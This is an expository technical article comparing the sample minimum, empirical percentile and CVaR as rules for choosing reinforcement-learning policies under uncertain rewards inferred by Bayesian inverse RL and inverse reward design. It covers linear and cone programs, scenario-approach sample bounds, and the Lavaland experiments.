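# Worst case, percentile and CVaR over sampled reward functions: three finite rules for risk-averse policies

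## Sampled rewards and three ways to be cautious about them

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment step by step and collects numerical rewards. The usual model is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to the next, a reward function that assigns a number to each state and action, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy maps each state to an action or to a probability for each action. When the agent knows the whole model, choosing a policy is a planning problem. The reward function is usually the difficulty, because people find it hard to write down numbers that capture what they want. Researchers have therefore built agents that infer the reward from evidence, but more than one reward function usually fits that evidence.

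An agent facing many possible rewards needs a rule for choosing a single policy. If mistakes would be serious, it makes sense to look at how each policy would do under the less favourable rewards. With a finite list of candidate rewards, the agent can rank policies by their worst result on the list, by a low percentile of their results, or by the average of their worst few results, which is called the conditional value at risk (CVaR). These three rules can rank the same policies in different orders.

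### Why the reward stays uncertain

One kind of evidence is behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent watches an expert perform a task and infers a reward that would explain what the expert did. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this problem ill-posed because infinitely many reward functions lead to the same optimal behaviour. Some of these are trivial variants, such as the same rewards doubled, but infinitely many can remain even after one fixes the scale. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this underspecification, which persists however many demonstrations the expert gives, from the uncertainty that comes from having only a few, which more data can reduce.

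The gaps tend to matter in states the expert never visited. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) describes a small grid of white and red cells in which the demonstrator stays on white and heads for the exit. The agent can tell that the demonstrator prefers white to red, but not by how much. If it starts in the top right corner, where it has no demonstration to copy, it doesn't know whether a shortcut across red is worth taking.

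A designer may instead write a reward function by hand. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that the agent should treat even this as an observation about what the designer wants, and interpret it in light of the environment the designer had in mind. For example, a designer expects a robot to cross grass and dirt, and writes a reward that works well there, but the robot later encounters lava. Any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour on grass and dirt, so the lava weight in the proxy reward (the paper's term for the reward the designer wrote) gives no information about whether the designer considers lava harmless or disastrous.

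### From evidence to samples

Bayesian inference turns this kind of ignorance into a probability distribution. The agent starts with a prior P(R) over reward functions and needs a likelihood P(D | R), the probability of seeing the demonstrations D if R were the true reward. Bayes' theorem then gives the posterior:

P(R | D) = P(D | R) · P(R) / P(D)

Ramachandran and Amir introduced this approach to inverse reinforcement learning in 2007, and most later work keeps their model of the expert as approximately rational. In state s, the expert chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(β Q\*(s, a)), where Q\*(s, a) is the expected discounted reward from taking a and acting optimally afterwards, and β measures how reliable the expert is. The expert acts at random when β = 0 and makes fewer mistakes as β grows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a model of the same form for hand-written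 rewards, in which a designer is more likely to write a proxy reward when the behaviour it produces in the training environment scores higher under the true reward.

These likelihoods are never zero, so a demonstration can make a reward function very improbable but can't rule it out. This affects what "the worst possible reward" means.

*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) explains that the posterior generally cannot be calculated analytically. The denominator P(D) is an integral over all reward functions, and evaluating the likelihood for even one of them may require solving a planning problem to find its Q\*. The proxy case is harder still because the likelihood has its own normalising constant, which must be computed over every proxy the designer might have written.

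The standard solution is Markov chain Monte Carlo. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) describes a chain that starts at a random reward function, generates a random neighbour, moves to it or stays put according to a probabilistic rule, and repeats. With a well-chosen rule, the chain visits each reward function in proportion to its posterior probability. The rule depends only on the ratio of two rewards' posterior probabilities, and P(D) cancels out of that ratio. The agent ends up with a list of reward functions rather than a formula for the posterior.

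Brown and colleagues discarded the first 500 entries in the chain and then kept only every fifth one, because neighbouring entries resemble each other. They used 2,000 sampled rewards in their grid experiment. The agent then gives each of its N sampled rewards the same weight, 1/N. Faster methods fit a distribution of a convenient shape to the posterior, but an agent that uses one will often still draw samples from the fitted distribution to compare policies.

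### A policy's return under each sample

The sampled rewards are R₁, …, R_N. The return of a policy π under R_i, written ρ(π, R_i), is the expected discounted total reward that π would earn if R_i were the true reward. Each policy therefore has a list of N returns, and the three rules operate only on that list.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximising the expected return over a distribution of rewards is equivalent to planning with the mean reward, because return is linear in the reward. Brown and colleagues write the return as the product of two vectors, one holding the rewards and the other holding the expected discounted number of times that the policy visits each state and action. Averaging a policy's returns over the sampled rewards therefore gives the same number as computing its return under the average reward. An agent that maximises this average acts as if it were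 certain of the mean reward, so it gains nothing from tracking the uncertainty.

The amount of uncertainty about the reward varies, but it can be large. In the 2026 paper, Bajgar and colleagues ran 100 random gridworlds of 64 cells, with demonstrations that covered at most 25 of them. They scaled returns so that a random policy earned 0 and the best policy earned 100 under the true reward. That best policy averaged −4.1 over the worst tenth of the posterior, because it does not try to avoid cells that the demonstrations gave no information about. A policy that maximised this average reached 62.1, and one that maximised the mean over the whole posterior reached 59.9. In these small worlds, deliberate caution therefore added little to what the Bayesian average already provided, and the difference is smaller than the standard errors.

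Each return is already an average over the randomness in the environment, so the spread of the list reflects only uncertainty about the reward. Suppose a policy ends in a coin flip worth 0 or 20 under every sampled reward function. Its return is 10 under every sample, so all three rules treat it as perfectly safe. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls the coin-flip kind of uncertainty internal and the other kind parametric. Internal uncertainty is the scatter in results when one policy is run many times in a single known model. Parametric uncertainty is the scatter between the policy's average results in many models drawn from the posterior. The corresponding terms elsewhere are aleatoric and epistemic. Much of the literature on percentiles and CVaR concerns internal risk. Its formulas also apply to a list of returns under sampled rewards, but a policy with little risk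 of one kind may have a lot of the other.

The other feature is that a cautious rule compares returns across different reward functions, which an ordinary planner never has to do. Adding a constant to one sampled reward leaves the best policy for that reward unchanged, but it can change whether that sample lands among the worst. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example with two actions. If the features are shifted, arbitrarily, so that the second action scores zero under every sampled reward, a worst-case agent will take the second action unless the first is better under every sample. One remedy, which Brown and colleagues offer as an alternative objective, is to measure each return against a reference, such as the demonstrator's return under the same reward. The three rules work the same way on the adjusted returns. The plain return is simpler and is the default in what follows.

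### Three targets and their finite versions

Suppose first that a cautious agent has the whole posterior over reward functions, not just samples from it. For a fixed policy, let X be the return when the reward function is drawn from that posterior.

The most cautious target is the return under the worst possible reward, which is the lowest value X can take. It depends only on which rewards are possible, not on how probable they are. Under the likelihood above, demonstrations never rule out any reward, so they don't change the set of possible rewards. If the prior is Gaussian, the rewards are unbounded below and the target is typically minus infinity for every policy. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* reports the same problem for agents that are unsure of the transition probabilities. With the usual prior, the worst case ranges over every conceivable transition, and the survey calls the criterion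 useless in that setting.

A milder target is the ε-quantile, a level that the return falls below with probability at most ε. Delage and Mannor proposed choosing policies this way in 2010, under the name of the percentile criterion. The agent looks for the policy π and the level y that make y as large as possible subject to

P( ρ(π, R) ≥ y ) ≥ 1 − ε

where the probability is over rewards R from the posterior. A condition of this form is a chance constraint: the return must reach y with probability at least 1 − ε, and the constraint is indifferent to what happens in the remaining cases. With ε = 5%, a policy that satisfies it delivers at least y under rewards that make up 95% of the posterior. As ε goes to zero, the percentile criterion turns into the worst case.

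CVaR at level ε is the average return over the worst fraction ε of rewards, so unlike the quantile, it depends on how low the returns in that tail are. For a continuous distribution, it is the expected value of X given that X lies at or below its ε-quantile. The tail is the low end here because a high return is good. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses the low end and notes that other papers average the right tail because they measure losses. Many papers write α = 0.95 for what is ε = 0.05 here, and others use α for the tail fraction itself.

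To compute the finite version of each target, the agent sorts a policy's N returns from lowest to highest, x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ … ≤ x_N.

- The sample minimum is x₁.
- The empirical percentile is x_k, where k is εN rounded up to a whole number.
- Sample CVaR is the average of the lowest εN returns.

If εN is not a whole number, the last return in the tail counts for a fraction. With 25 samples and ε = 10% the tail holds two and a half samples, so sample CVaR is (x₁ + x₂ + ½x₃) / 2.5. *Ordered Risk Minimization* (2023) derives this weighting, in its mirror image for losses, from a formula that covers every case at once. For returns, the formula is

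CVaR = max over σ of [ σ − (1 / εN) · Σ max(0, σ − x_i) ]

Brown and colleagues use this version because the conditional-average definition fails when individual samples have nonzero probability. For any policy, the minimum is never higher than CVaR, and CVaR is never higher than the percentile. If the tail holds only one sample, as with 20 samples at ε = 5%, all three scores are equal.

Chen and Bowling's k-of-N measure, from 2012, is closely related to sample CVaR. To evaluate a policy, we draw N models from the posterior, find the k in which the policy does worst, and pick one of those k at random. For a given draw of N models, the expected return is the average of the k lowest returns. The k-of-N measure also averages over fresh draws of the N models, whereas sample CVaR uses one fixed list.

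### An example with twenty samples

For example, if N = 20 and ε = 10%, the tail holds two samples. Three policies have the following two lowest returns.

| Policy | Lowest | Second lowest | Minimum | Percentile | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | **4** | 4 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 9 | 0 | **9** | 4.5 |
| C | 3 | 7 | 3 | 7 | **5** |

Three agents have the same samples and make no arithmetical mistakes. The one that maximises the sample minimum chooses A, the one that maximises the percentile chooses B, and the one that maximises sample CVaR chooses C.

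B wins on the percentile because only the second-lowest return counts, so B would still win if its lowest return were −1,000. The minimum ignores everything but the lowest return, so A would still win on it if C's second-lowest return rose from 7 to 70. CVaR depends on both returns, so a good one can make up for a bad one. If B's second-lowest return were 11 instead of 9, its CVaR would be 5.5, higher than C's, even though its lowest return is 0.

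With 20 samples and ε = 10%, the value in the percentile column could reasonably be either the second-lowest or the third-lowest return, depending on the convention. The second-lowest is the smallest value with at least 10% of the samples at or below it. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, index the empirical quantile this way, as does *Optimal Thompson Sampling strategies for support-aware CVaR bandits* (2020). Brown and colleagues instead use the largest value that at least 90% of the outcomes equal or exceed. This is the third-lowest return, since 18 of the 20 samples are at or above it. The definition in Brown and Niekum's earlier paper, which concerns losses, also gives the third-worst case, as does a chance constraint if one simply counts samples.

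The two conventions differ only when εN is a whole number, and for a continuous posterior without gaps they describe the same quantile. From here on, the percentile is x_k, the second-lowest return in this example, which is more cautious by one sample. With a tail this small, one sample can reverse a ranking. If the third-lowest returns were 12 for A, 9 for B and 8 for C, A would rank first under the other convention, although it ranks last by the percentile in the table.

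## The case for the minimum over sampled rewards

The sample minimum is the lowest return under any counting convention, so changing the convention can't reorder the policies it ranks. It also has no tail level to choose. A designer who uses the percentile or CVaR must decide whether to focus on the worst 10% of rewards or the worst 1%, often with little basis for choosing, and the decision can change the policy. The minimum is also the only one of the three rules under which the agent can neither ignore a low return nor offset it with a better one.

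### A linear program

The minimum is also easy to optimise. A policy's return is linear in its occupancies μ(s, a), the expected discounted number of times that it takes action a in state s. Let p₀(s) be the probability of starting in s, and P(s | s′, a′) the probability of moving to s after taking a′ in s′. Some policy produces a given set of occupancies exactly when none of them is negative and, for every state s,

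Σ_a μ(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ · Σ_{s′,a′} P(s | s′, a′) · μ(s′, a′)

This equation balances the visits to s against the starts there plus the discounted arrivals. Subject to these conditions on μ, the agent solves

maximise y over μ and y, subject to
y ≤ Σ_{s,a} μ(s, a) · R_i(s, a) for i = 1, …, N

For a given μ, the largest y that satisfies the constraints is the lowest of the N returns, so the optimal y is the highest minimum return that any policy can achieve over the samples. Dividing μ(s, a) by the total for state s gives the probability that the policy takes a in s. The objective and constraints are linear, so standard software finds a global optimum. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point to a linear program of this kind, published by Syed and colleagues in 2008, for planning against the worst of several sampled rewards. In *Stable and Robust LQR Design via Scenario Approach*, Scampicchio,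 Aravkin and Pillonetto (2020) also use an extra variable with one constraint per sample, to design a controller whose worst sampled cost is low.

The best policy often has to randomise. Suppose the agent makes a single choice between two actions. The first is worth 1 under one sampled reward and 0 under the other, and the second has these values reversed. Either action alone has a sample minimum of 0, while choosing between them with a fair coin has an expected return of ½ under both samples. The coin adds internal risk, which none of the three rules counts.

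By linear programming duality, the policy that maximises the minimum return is also optimal for a weighted average of the sampled reward functions. The weights are those that make the best achievable return as low as possible, and usually only a few samples have nonzero weight.

### A guarantee for a policy fixed in advance

The policy's minimum return over the sampled rewards supports the claim that few rewards in the posterior would give the policy a lower return. The minimum makes no sense as an estimate of the worst possible return, which can be minus infinity.

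Take a policy that someone fixed before drawing the samples, and let q be the ε-quantile of its return. More than a fraction ε of the posterior lies below the sample minimum only if the sample minimum is above q, which happens only if all N samples land above q. Each of them does so with probability 1 − ε, and they are independent, so

P( more than ε of rewards fall below the sample minimum ) = (1 − ε)^N

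The only assumption about the posterior is that it gives a continuous distribution of returns. If some returns have positive probability, the right-hand side is an upper bound.

Setting the right-hand side to the failure chance δ gives the number of samples needed. For δ = 5%, N = 59 is enough for ε = 5%, and N = 299 for ε = 1%. Lowering δ from 5% to one in a million raises N only from 59 to 270 when ε = 5%. A fresh reward is as likely as any of the N samples to be the lowest of all N + 1, so the average violation, the probability that it falls below the sample minimum, is 1/(N + 1).

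An agent can always use this result if it holds some samples back. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, train a policy on one set of sampled environments and certify it on another. The uncertainty in their environments is about transition probabilities, such as the effect of wind on a drone, but the same reasoning applies to rewards. The certificate is valid whatever method produced the policy, including a learning algorithm with no guarantees of its own.

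### When the same samples choose the policy

The derivation fails when the agent uses all its samples to choose the policy, as it usually would, because the chosen policy is the one that did best on those particular samples. With many policies to choose from, some will look robust only because the samples happened to miss the rewards under which they do badly.

The scenario approach, a branch of optimisation theory, deals with this problem. In *Uncertain convex programs*, Calafiore and Campi (2005) considered a decision-maker who minimises a linear cost subject to convex constraints that depend on a random quantity. The decision-maker samples N constraints, solves the problem with only those, and wants to know how often the solution will violate a newly sampled constraint. In the reward program, each sampled reward contributes one constraint, and a policy violates a new constraint if its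 return under the new reward is below y.

Their answer relies on support constraints, which are the sampled constraints whose removal would change the solution. A convex problem with d decision variables has at most d of them. Now imagine drawing N + 1 rewards and setting one aside at random. If the policy computed from the other N falls short of y on the missing reward, then putting that reward back must change the solution, which makes it a support constraint of the full problem. At most d of the N + 1 rewards are support constraints, so

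expected violation probability ≤ d / (N + 1)

Calafiore and Campi turned this average into a guarantee with Markov's inequality. The violation probability is at most ε, except with probability δ, if N is at least d/(εδ) − 1. For small δ that is impractical: with d = 10, ε = 5% and δ = 10⁻⁵, it comes to about 20 million samples. Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, later proved a much stronger result. If V is the violation probability of the solution and C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N, then

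P( V > ε ) ≤ Σ_{i=0}^{d−1} C(N, i) · ε^i · (1 − ε)^(N−i)

The right-hand side is the chance that an event of probability ε occurs fewer than d times in N independent trials. With d = 1, it reduces to (1 − ε)^N, as for the fixed policy. In the case that needed 20 million samples, 581 are now enough.

The proof starts with problems that always have exactly d support constraints. Take the solution based on some d of the N samples, and let v be its violation probability. Those d samples are the support constraints of the whole problem if their solution also satisfies the other N − d constraints, which happens with probability (1 − v)^(N−d). Exactly one of the C(N, d) possible sets is the support set, so the probabilities for all the sets add up to 1 for every N. Campi and Garatti show that this is possible only if P(v ≤ α) = α^d, and integrating over v > ε gives the binomial sum. For these problems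 the bound is an equality, so nobody can improve it without further assumptions. In other convex problems, violations above ε are at most as likely.

### How many dimensions a reward has

The guarantee weakens as the number of variables, d, grows, and even a small Markov decision process has many. A gridworld with 64 cells and 4 actions has 256 occupancies. The 64 balance equations leave 192 of them free, and y brings d to 193. With N = 2,000, the guarantee is weak, because it ensures only that the expected violation is at most 193/2,001, or nearly 10%.

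Fortunately, reward functions often have a simpler structure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of k features, such as indicators for types of terrain. If φ(s, a) is the feature vector and w_i is the i-th sampled vector of weights, the return is

ρ(π, R_i) = w_i · Φ(π), with Φ(π) = Σ_{s,a} μ(s, a) · φ(s, a)

Here Φ(π) contains the policy's k expected discounted feature counts. Two policies with the same counts have the same return under every reward in the family. The agent therefore chooses a point in a k-dimensional convex set, along with the number y, so d = k + 1 however large the world is. Schildbach, Fagiano and Morari (2012), in *Randomized Solutions to Convex Programs with Multiple Chance Constraints*, prove more generally that directions in which the uncertain constraint leaves the decision unrestricted don't count towards the dimension. They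 call the number of remaining directions the support rank.

With k = 3 features and N = 2,000 samples, d is 4 and the expected violation is at most 4/2,001, or 0.2%. By the binomial sum, the chance that more than 0.5% of rewards fall below y is at most about 1%, and the chance that more than 1% do is at most about three in a million. If a 5% chance of failure is acceptable, N = 153 is enough for ε = 5% and N = 773 for ε = 1%. The fixed policy needed 59 and 299, so choosing the policy on the same samples multiplies the number needed by about 2.6.

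Many authors use a simpler sufficient condition. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (Zieglmeier, Recke and Hudoba de Badyn, 2026) gives it as N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + d). This condition is convenient, but it requires 1,400 samples where the binomial sum requires 773.

### Assumptions, and bounds that count support constraints

The guarantee requires independent samples from a single distribution. Entries of a Markov chain aren't fully independent even if the agent keeps only every fifth one, so 2,000 of them may carry the information of far fewer independent draws. Calafiore and Campi also note that the same distribution is used to draw the samples and to measure how often violations occur. A guarantee based on posterior samples therefore applies to new draws from the same posterior. If the posterior is wrong, the guarantee may not hold for the true reward.

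The reward program always has a solution, because y can be as low as necessary. It therefore doesn't need the extension in *Random Convex Programs* (Calafiore, 2010), which covers problems whose sampled constraints may have no common solution. Those problems can have d + 1 support constraints. If the reward program has several optimal solutions, a fixed tie-breaking rule is enough, such as taking the one with the smallest norm.

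Convexity is a more serious restriction. The set of occupancies is convex because policies may randomise. If the agent has to use a deterministic policy, it is choosing among separate points, and there may be more than d support constraints. *Computing Essential Sets for Convex and Non-convex Scenario Problems* (Geng, Xie and Modarresi, 2019) cites an extreme case in which every sample is a support constraint, so the theorem guarantees only that a probability is at most 1. However, *Chance-constrained Unit Commitment via the Scenario Approach* (2019) points out that the proofs use convexity only to limit the number of support constraints. Any other limit on that number would also work, provided that the support constraints alone determine the solution.

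For deterministic policies in a small world, there is also an elementary alternative. With M candidate policies, the probability that the fixed-policy guarantee fails for at least one of them is at most M(1 − ε)^N. The required sample size grows only with the logarithm of M, so the result can be usable even when M is very large. A policy from gradient-based training may not be the exact optimum of anything, so the natural choice there is a certificate on held-back samples.

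Later bounds replace d with the number of support constraints that the solution turns out to have. *Sieving out Unnecessary Constraints in Scenario Optimization* (Picallo and Dörfler, 2019) gives an example in which the decision vector must lie within a sphere of random radius. Only the smallest sampled radius matters, so there is one support constraint whether the vector has 30 components or 100. With ε = 5% and δ = 0.1%, the binomial sum nevertheless requires 923 samples for 30 components and 2,230 for 100. The radii are normal with mean 3 and standard deviation 1, and 95% of them exceed 1.35, but the smallest of 923 averages −0.21, so typically there is no solution. Counting irrelevant dimensions increases the number of samples required, which makes the minimum more cautious.

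To use the newer bound, the agent solves the program, counts the support constraints, and looks up the violation level for that count. The bound requires non-degeneracy, meaning that the support constraints alone would give the same solution as the full set. As *A Posteriori Probabilistic Bounds of Convex Scenario Programs with Validation Tests* (2019) explains, every support constraint of a convex problem is active, but not every active constraint is a support constraint. In the reward program, the active samples are those under which the chosen policy's return is exactly y, so the number of samples tied for lowest is a safe upper limit on the count.

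For non-convex problems, Geng and colleagues give a formula that doesn't require the non-degeneracy condition. It uses the size of any subset of samples from which the same algorithm would produce the same solution as the full set. The table compares the bounds for N = 2,000 and δ = 5%. Bounds that depend on the size of the gridworld are calculated for 64 cells and 4 actions.

| How the agent gets its policy | What the bound relies on | Largest violation probability |
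|---|---|---|
| Fixed before sampling | Independent samples only | 0.15% |
| Optimal randomised policy | d = 4, known in advance | 0.39% |
| Optimal randomised policy | 4 support constraints, counted afterwards | 0.62% |
| Optimal randomised policy | d = 193, known in advance | 10.8% |
| Any algorithm | 4 samples that reproduce the solution | 1.9% |
| Best deterministic policy | Number of policies, 4⁶⁴ | 4.5% |

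Counting afterwards is much better than relying on d = 193 but somewhat worse than knowing from the start that d = 4, so an agent whose rewards are linear in a few features does best to use that fact.

### Worst-case planning in Lavaland

Inverse reward design is the best-known use of the sample minimum for an uncertain reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues sample weight vectors from the posterior given the proxy reward, and choose the trajectory whose lowest reward across the samples is highest. They tested the method in a gridworld called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps replaced 5% of the terrain with lava, which the designer had never considered. They measured the fraction of test runs in which the robot entered a lava cell, and compared it with the fraction for a robot that treated the proxy reward as the true reward.

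Two of the four conditions gave the robot direct indicators of terrain. One tested for side effects by giving lava its own indicator, whose weight could not be inferred from the training maps. The other tested for reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score in a way the designer did not intend. In this condition, two sensors indicated the same terrain for every cell in training, but at test time lava read as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other.

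The remaining conditions were harder because the robot saw only 50 numbers per cell, drawn from a Gaussian distribution that depended on the hidden terrain type. The designer's proxy gave +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. In one version, a linear regression on 1,000 labelled examples predicted these rewards from the raw numbers, and in the other, a classifier first sorted each cell into one of the three known types.

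The cautious robot entered lava less often than the literal one. The results with raw observations were much like those with direct indicators. All methods did worse with the classifier, which was fairly likely to misclassify at least one lava cell as the target.

These results support combining a posterior with worst-case planning. They are weaker evidence for the minimum itself, because the experiment did not test a robot that used the same posterior with a percentile, CVaR or the mean. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave a comparison of risk-averse methods to future work. The measure also omits the downsides of caution, so a robot that never moved would get a perfect score.

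### The arbitrary zero point

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had to decide what a reward of zero should mean before running their main experiment. The evidence often doesn't settle this, but the choice can change which sampled reward function counts as worst.

Suppose policy A has returns of 10 and 2 under two sampled rewards, and policy B has returns of 6 and 3. B has the better minimum, 3 against 2. If we subtract 10 from every return under the first reward, A has 0 and 2, B has −4 and 3, and A has the better minimum. A still has the higher return under the first reward and B under the second, by the same margins as before, but the worst case for both policies is now the first reward instead of the second. Rescaling a single reward function can also change which policy has the better minimum.

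Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points for the returns:

- **The initial state.** The robot's starting position is worth zero under every sample. When the samples disagree strongly about everything else, the robot tends to stay where it is.
- **Behaviour in training.** The feature counts that the proxy reward produced on the training map are worth zero, so the robot's default is to behave as it would have there.
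- **The other trajectories.** The reference is the logarithm of the sum, over all trajectories, of the exponential of their reward. This adjusts for how much reward is available in the environment under each sample.

The training reference worked best in their preliminary comparison. They attribute this to the similarity between training and test maps, where the robot could usually find a route much like one from training. They expect the right choice of reference to depend on the situation.

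The scenario theorem still holds under all of these adjustments. Each one subtracts a number that depends on the sampled weights but not on the policy, so the constraints remain linear and d is still k + 1. But the guarantee now applies to the adjusted return. For example, if the reference is the initial state, the guarantee limits how often the policy's return minus the return from staying put falls below y. This may be more meaningful than a guarantee about a return whose zero point is arbitrary.

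### Taking the minimum at every step

So far the agent has looked for a single sampled reward that is worst for the policy as a whole. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tried taking the minimum separately at each time step, so that one sample can supply the reward for the first cell on a route and another for the second. For a trajectory s₁, s₂, …, s_T, the two scores satisfy

Σ_t min_i R_i(s_t) ≤ min_i Σ_t R_i(s_t)

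For any sample j, the lowest reward at each step is no higher than R_j(s_t), so the sum of these lowest rewards is no higher than the total under R_j. This includes the sample with the lowest total. The inequality still holds after discounting and averaging over random trajectories. It also holds after averaging over prompts when a language model's response gets the lowest score from several reward models. The two sides are equal only if one sample gives the lowest reward at every step with nonzero weight.

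Taking the minimum over whole returns can lead to a different choice from taking it at each step. Suppose a short route crosses two unfamiliar cells, worth −10 and +4 under one sample and +4 and −10 under the other, while a detour is worth −8 under both. The short route totals −6 under either sample, so the whole-return minimum favours it. The step-by-step minimum gives the short route −20 and so favours the detour, although neither sample gives the short route a total near −20.

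Taking the minimum at each step makes planning simpler, because it is ordinary planning with the single reward function min_i R_i(s, a). It also performed substantially better in Lavaland. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect this was because their samples only roughly represented the posterior. With a minimum at each step, the robot can rely on a different pessimistic sample for each type of terrain, whereas a whole-return minimum requires one sample that is pessimistic about all of them. Suppose each of two unfamiliar terrains has a one in ten chance of being rated dangerous in any sample, independently of the other. Among 50 samples, each terrain is then almost certainly rated dangerous in at least one, but there is about a 60% chance that no single sample rates both as dangerous.

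If this explanation is right, the extra pessimism made up for having too few good samples. The pessimism would be less useful with a larger and more accurate set of samples, and the agent would still have to plan for combinations of rewards that may be very unlikely under the posterior.

### Excessive caution and irreversible errors

The usual objection to worst-case planning is that it gives up too much. Picallo and Dörfler warn that improbable extreme values can restrict the available decisions so severely that performance suffers or no decision remains feasible. Calafiore and Campi construct an extreme case in which the minimum objective value is 1,000,000 if every possible constraint must be satisfied, but zero if a set of constraints with a total probability of one in a million is ignored. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that their own robot avoids unfamiliar things whether they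 are bad or good, so it would stay away from an unexpected pot of gold as well as from lava.

Part of the objection applies to the true worst case more than to the sample minimum. In Calafiore and Campi's example, 2,000 samples would have only a 0.2% chance of including one of the constraints that raise the objective value, and otherwise the sampled solution would also have an objective value of zero. For the same reason, the sample minimum offers little protection against very rare disasters. The scenario theorem limits how often a fresh reward gives a return below y, but not how far below y that return may be.

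The best reply to the rest of the objection is that some errors are irreversible. A robot that passes up a pot of gold can go back for it once someone tells it that gold is valuable, but a robot that has driven into lava cannot use any later correction. If the designer is available, caution only causes a delay, so it is reasonable for the agent to reject a plan that scores badly under even one sampled reward until it knows more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be key to making good use of the posterior.

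This argument is strong when the agent has a safe fallback, such as waiting, and can expect the uncertainty to shrink. It is much weaker when delay is harmful, or when every available policy does terribly under some sampled reward. In the latter case, the minimum selects the policy with the highest worst-case return, even if another policy would be far better under almost all the other samples.

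## The case for an empirical percentile

A designer who finds the minimum too cautious can let the agent disregard a stated fraction of the sampled rewards. With ε = 5%, the agent looks for a policy that earns at least y under 95% of plausible rewards, with y as high as possible. Someone who knows nothing about posteriors can understand this guarantee and decide whether y is good enough. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz (2019), in *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, note that service industries already use quantiles this way, for instance to state the smallest investment that guarantees a given level of service. In their application, an agency stocks perishable relief supplies during a famine or a war, and the criterion gives the budget that will cover the expected costs with a chosen probability. According to *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019),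 such a guarantee also lets stakeholders choose to gather more data or switch to another strategy.

The empirical percentile estimates the same quantity however many rewards the agent samples. For a policy fixed in advance, the average fraction of the posterior that lies below x_k is k/(N + 1). With ε = 5%, this is 4.8% for 20 samples and 5.0% for 1,000. For the sample minimum, it drops from 4.8% to 0.1%. A designer who draws more samples just to measure the uncertainty better will therefore also make the minimum a more cautious criterion, whereas the percentile will only become a better estimate.

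The percentile also doesn't depend on how bad the very worst samples are, which is useful because those are often the samples the agent has least reason to trust. If the prior is Gaussian, a long enough list of samples will contain some very large negative rewards for states that no demonstration visited. Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Toward Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Robot Learning from Demonstration*, choose a percentile for this reason. They consider it much more conservative than expected performance but less sensitive than an absolute worst case, which can depend on extreme rewards that may not match the demonstrations. The drawback is that a percentile doesn't distinguish a mild shortfall from a catastrophe in the worst 5% of samples.

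### Delage and Mannor's criterion

Delage and Mannor (2010) brought this criterion to Markov decision processes with uncertain rewards or transition probabilities in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*. They present it as a trade-off between optimistic and pessimistic views, which ε controls. At ε = 50%, for example, the criterion is the median return. Their earlier conference paper, *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration*, also proposed a strategy for spending money, time or computation on actions that reduce the uncertainty.

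Some forms of the percentile problem can be solved efficiently, while others are highly intractable. Meraklı and Küçükyavuz summarise the results as showing that the problem is intractable in general but easy when rewards are Gaussian.

The policies that reach a given percentile need not form a convex set, and an algorithm that makes small improvements can get stuck at a policy far from the best one. With 20 samples and ε = 10%, for example, the percentile is the second-lowest return. One policy earns −10 under the first sample and 5 under the other 19. Another earns −10 under the second sample and 5 under the rest. Both have a percentile of 5. If the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between them, its expected return is −2.5 under each of the first two samples and 5 under the rest. This raises the minimum from −10 to −2.5 but lowers the percentile from 5 to −2.5.

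The general problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in time that grows only polynomially with its size. Suppose the posterior consists of N equally likely reward functions. Under each one, "the return is at least y" is a linear inequality in the occupancies μ, and the agent wants to know whether any policy satisfies 95% of these inequalities. Satisfying as many linear inequalities as possible from a given list is a standard NP-hard problem. The hard part is choosing which 5% to ignore. Once those are chosen, the linear program for the minimum finds the best policy for the rest.

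With Gaussian rewards, there is no such choice to make. Put the rewards for all states and actions into a vector with mean m and covariance matrix Σ. A policy's return is a weighted sum of these rewards, with the occupancies as weights, so it is also Gaussian. Its mean is μ·m and its variance is μᵀΣμ. A Gaussian quantile lies a fixed number of standard deviations below the mean:

ε-quantile of the return = μ·m − z · √(μᵀΣμ)

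where z is 1.645 for ε = 5% and 2.326 for ε = 1%. For example, a policy with a mean return of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 has a 5% quantile of 3.4. A policy with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 1 has a quantile of 6.4, so the agent prefers it.

The standard deviation is the length of the vector Σ^{1/2}μ, and length is a convex function. For ε up to 50%, the quantile is therefore concave in μ, and a mixture of two policies is never worse than the worse of the two. Writing t for the standard deviation, the agent solves

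maximise μ·m − z·t over μ and t, subject to ‖Σ^{1/2}μ‖ ≤ t

together with the balance equations for μ. The constraint on t describes a cone, which is why optimisers call this a second-order cone program. Standard software finds its global optimum efficiently.

The posterior from Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning is generally not Gaussian, since the likelihood has a different form. But an agent that already approximates its posterior with a Gaussian can use the formula to optimise the percentile without samples. The accuracy of the result depends on how well the Gaussian matches the posterior's tail.

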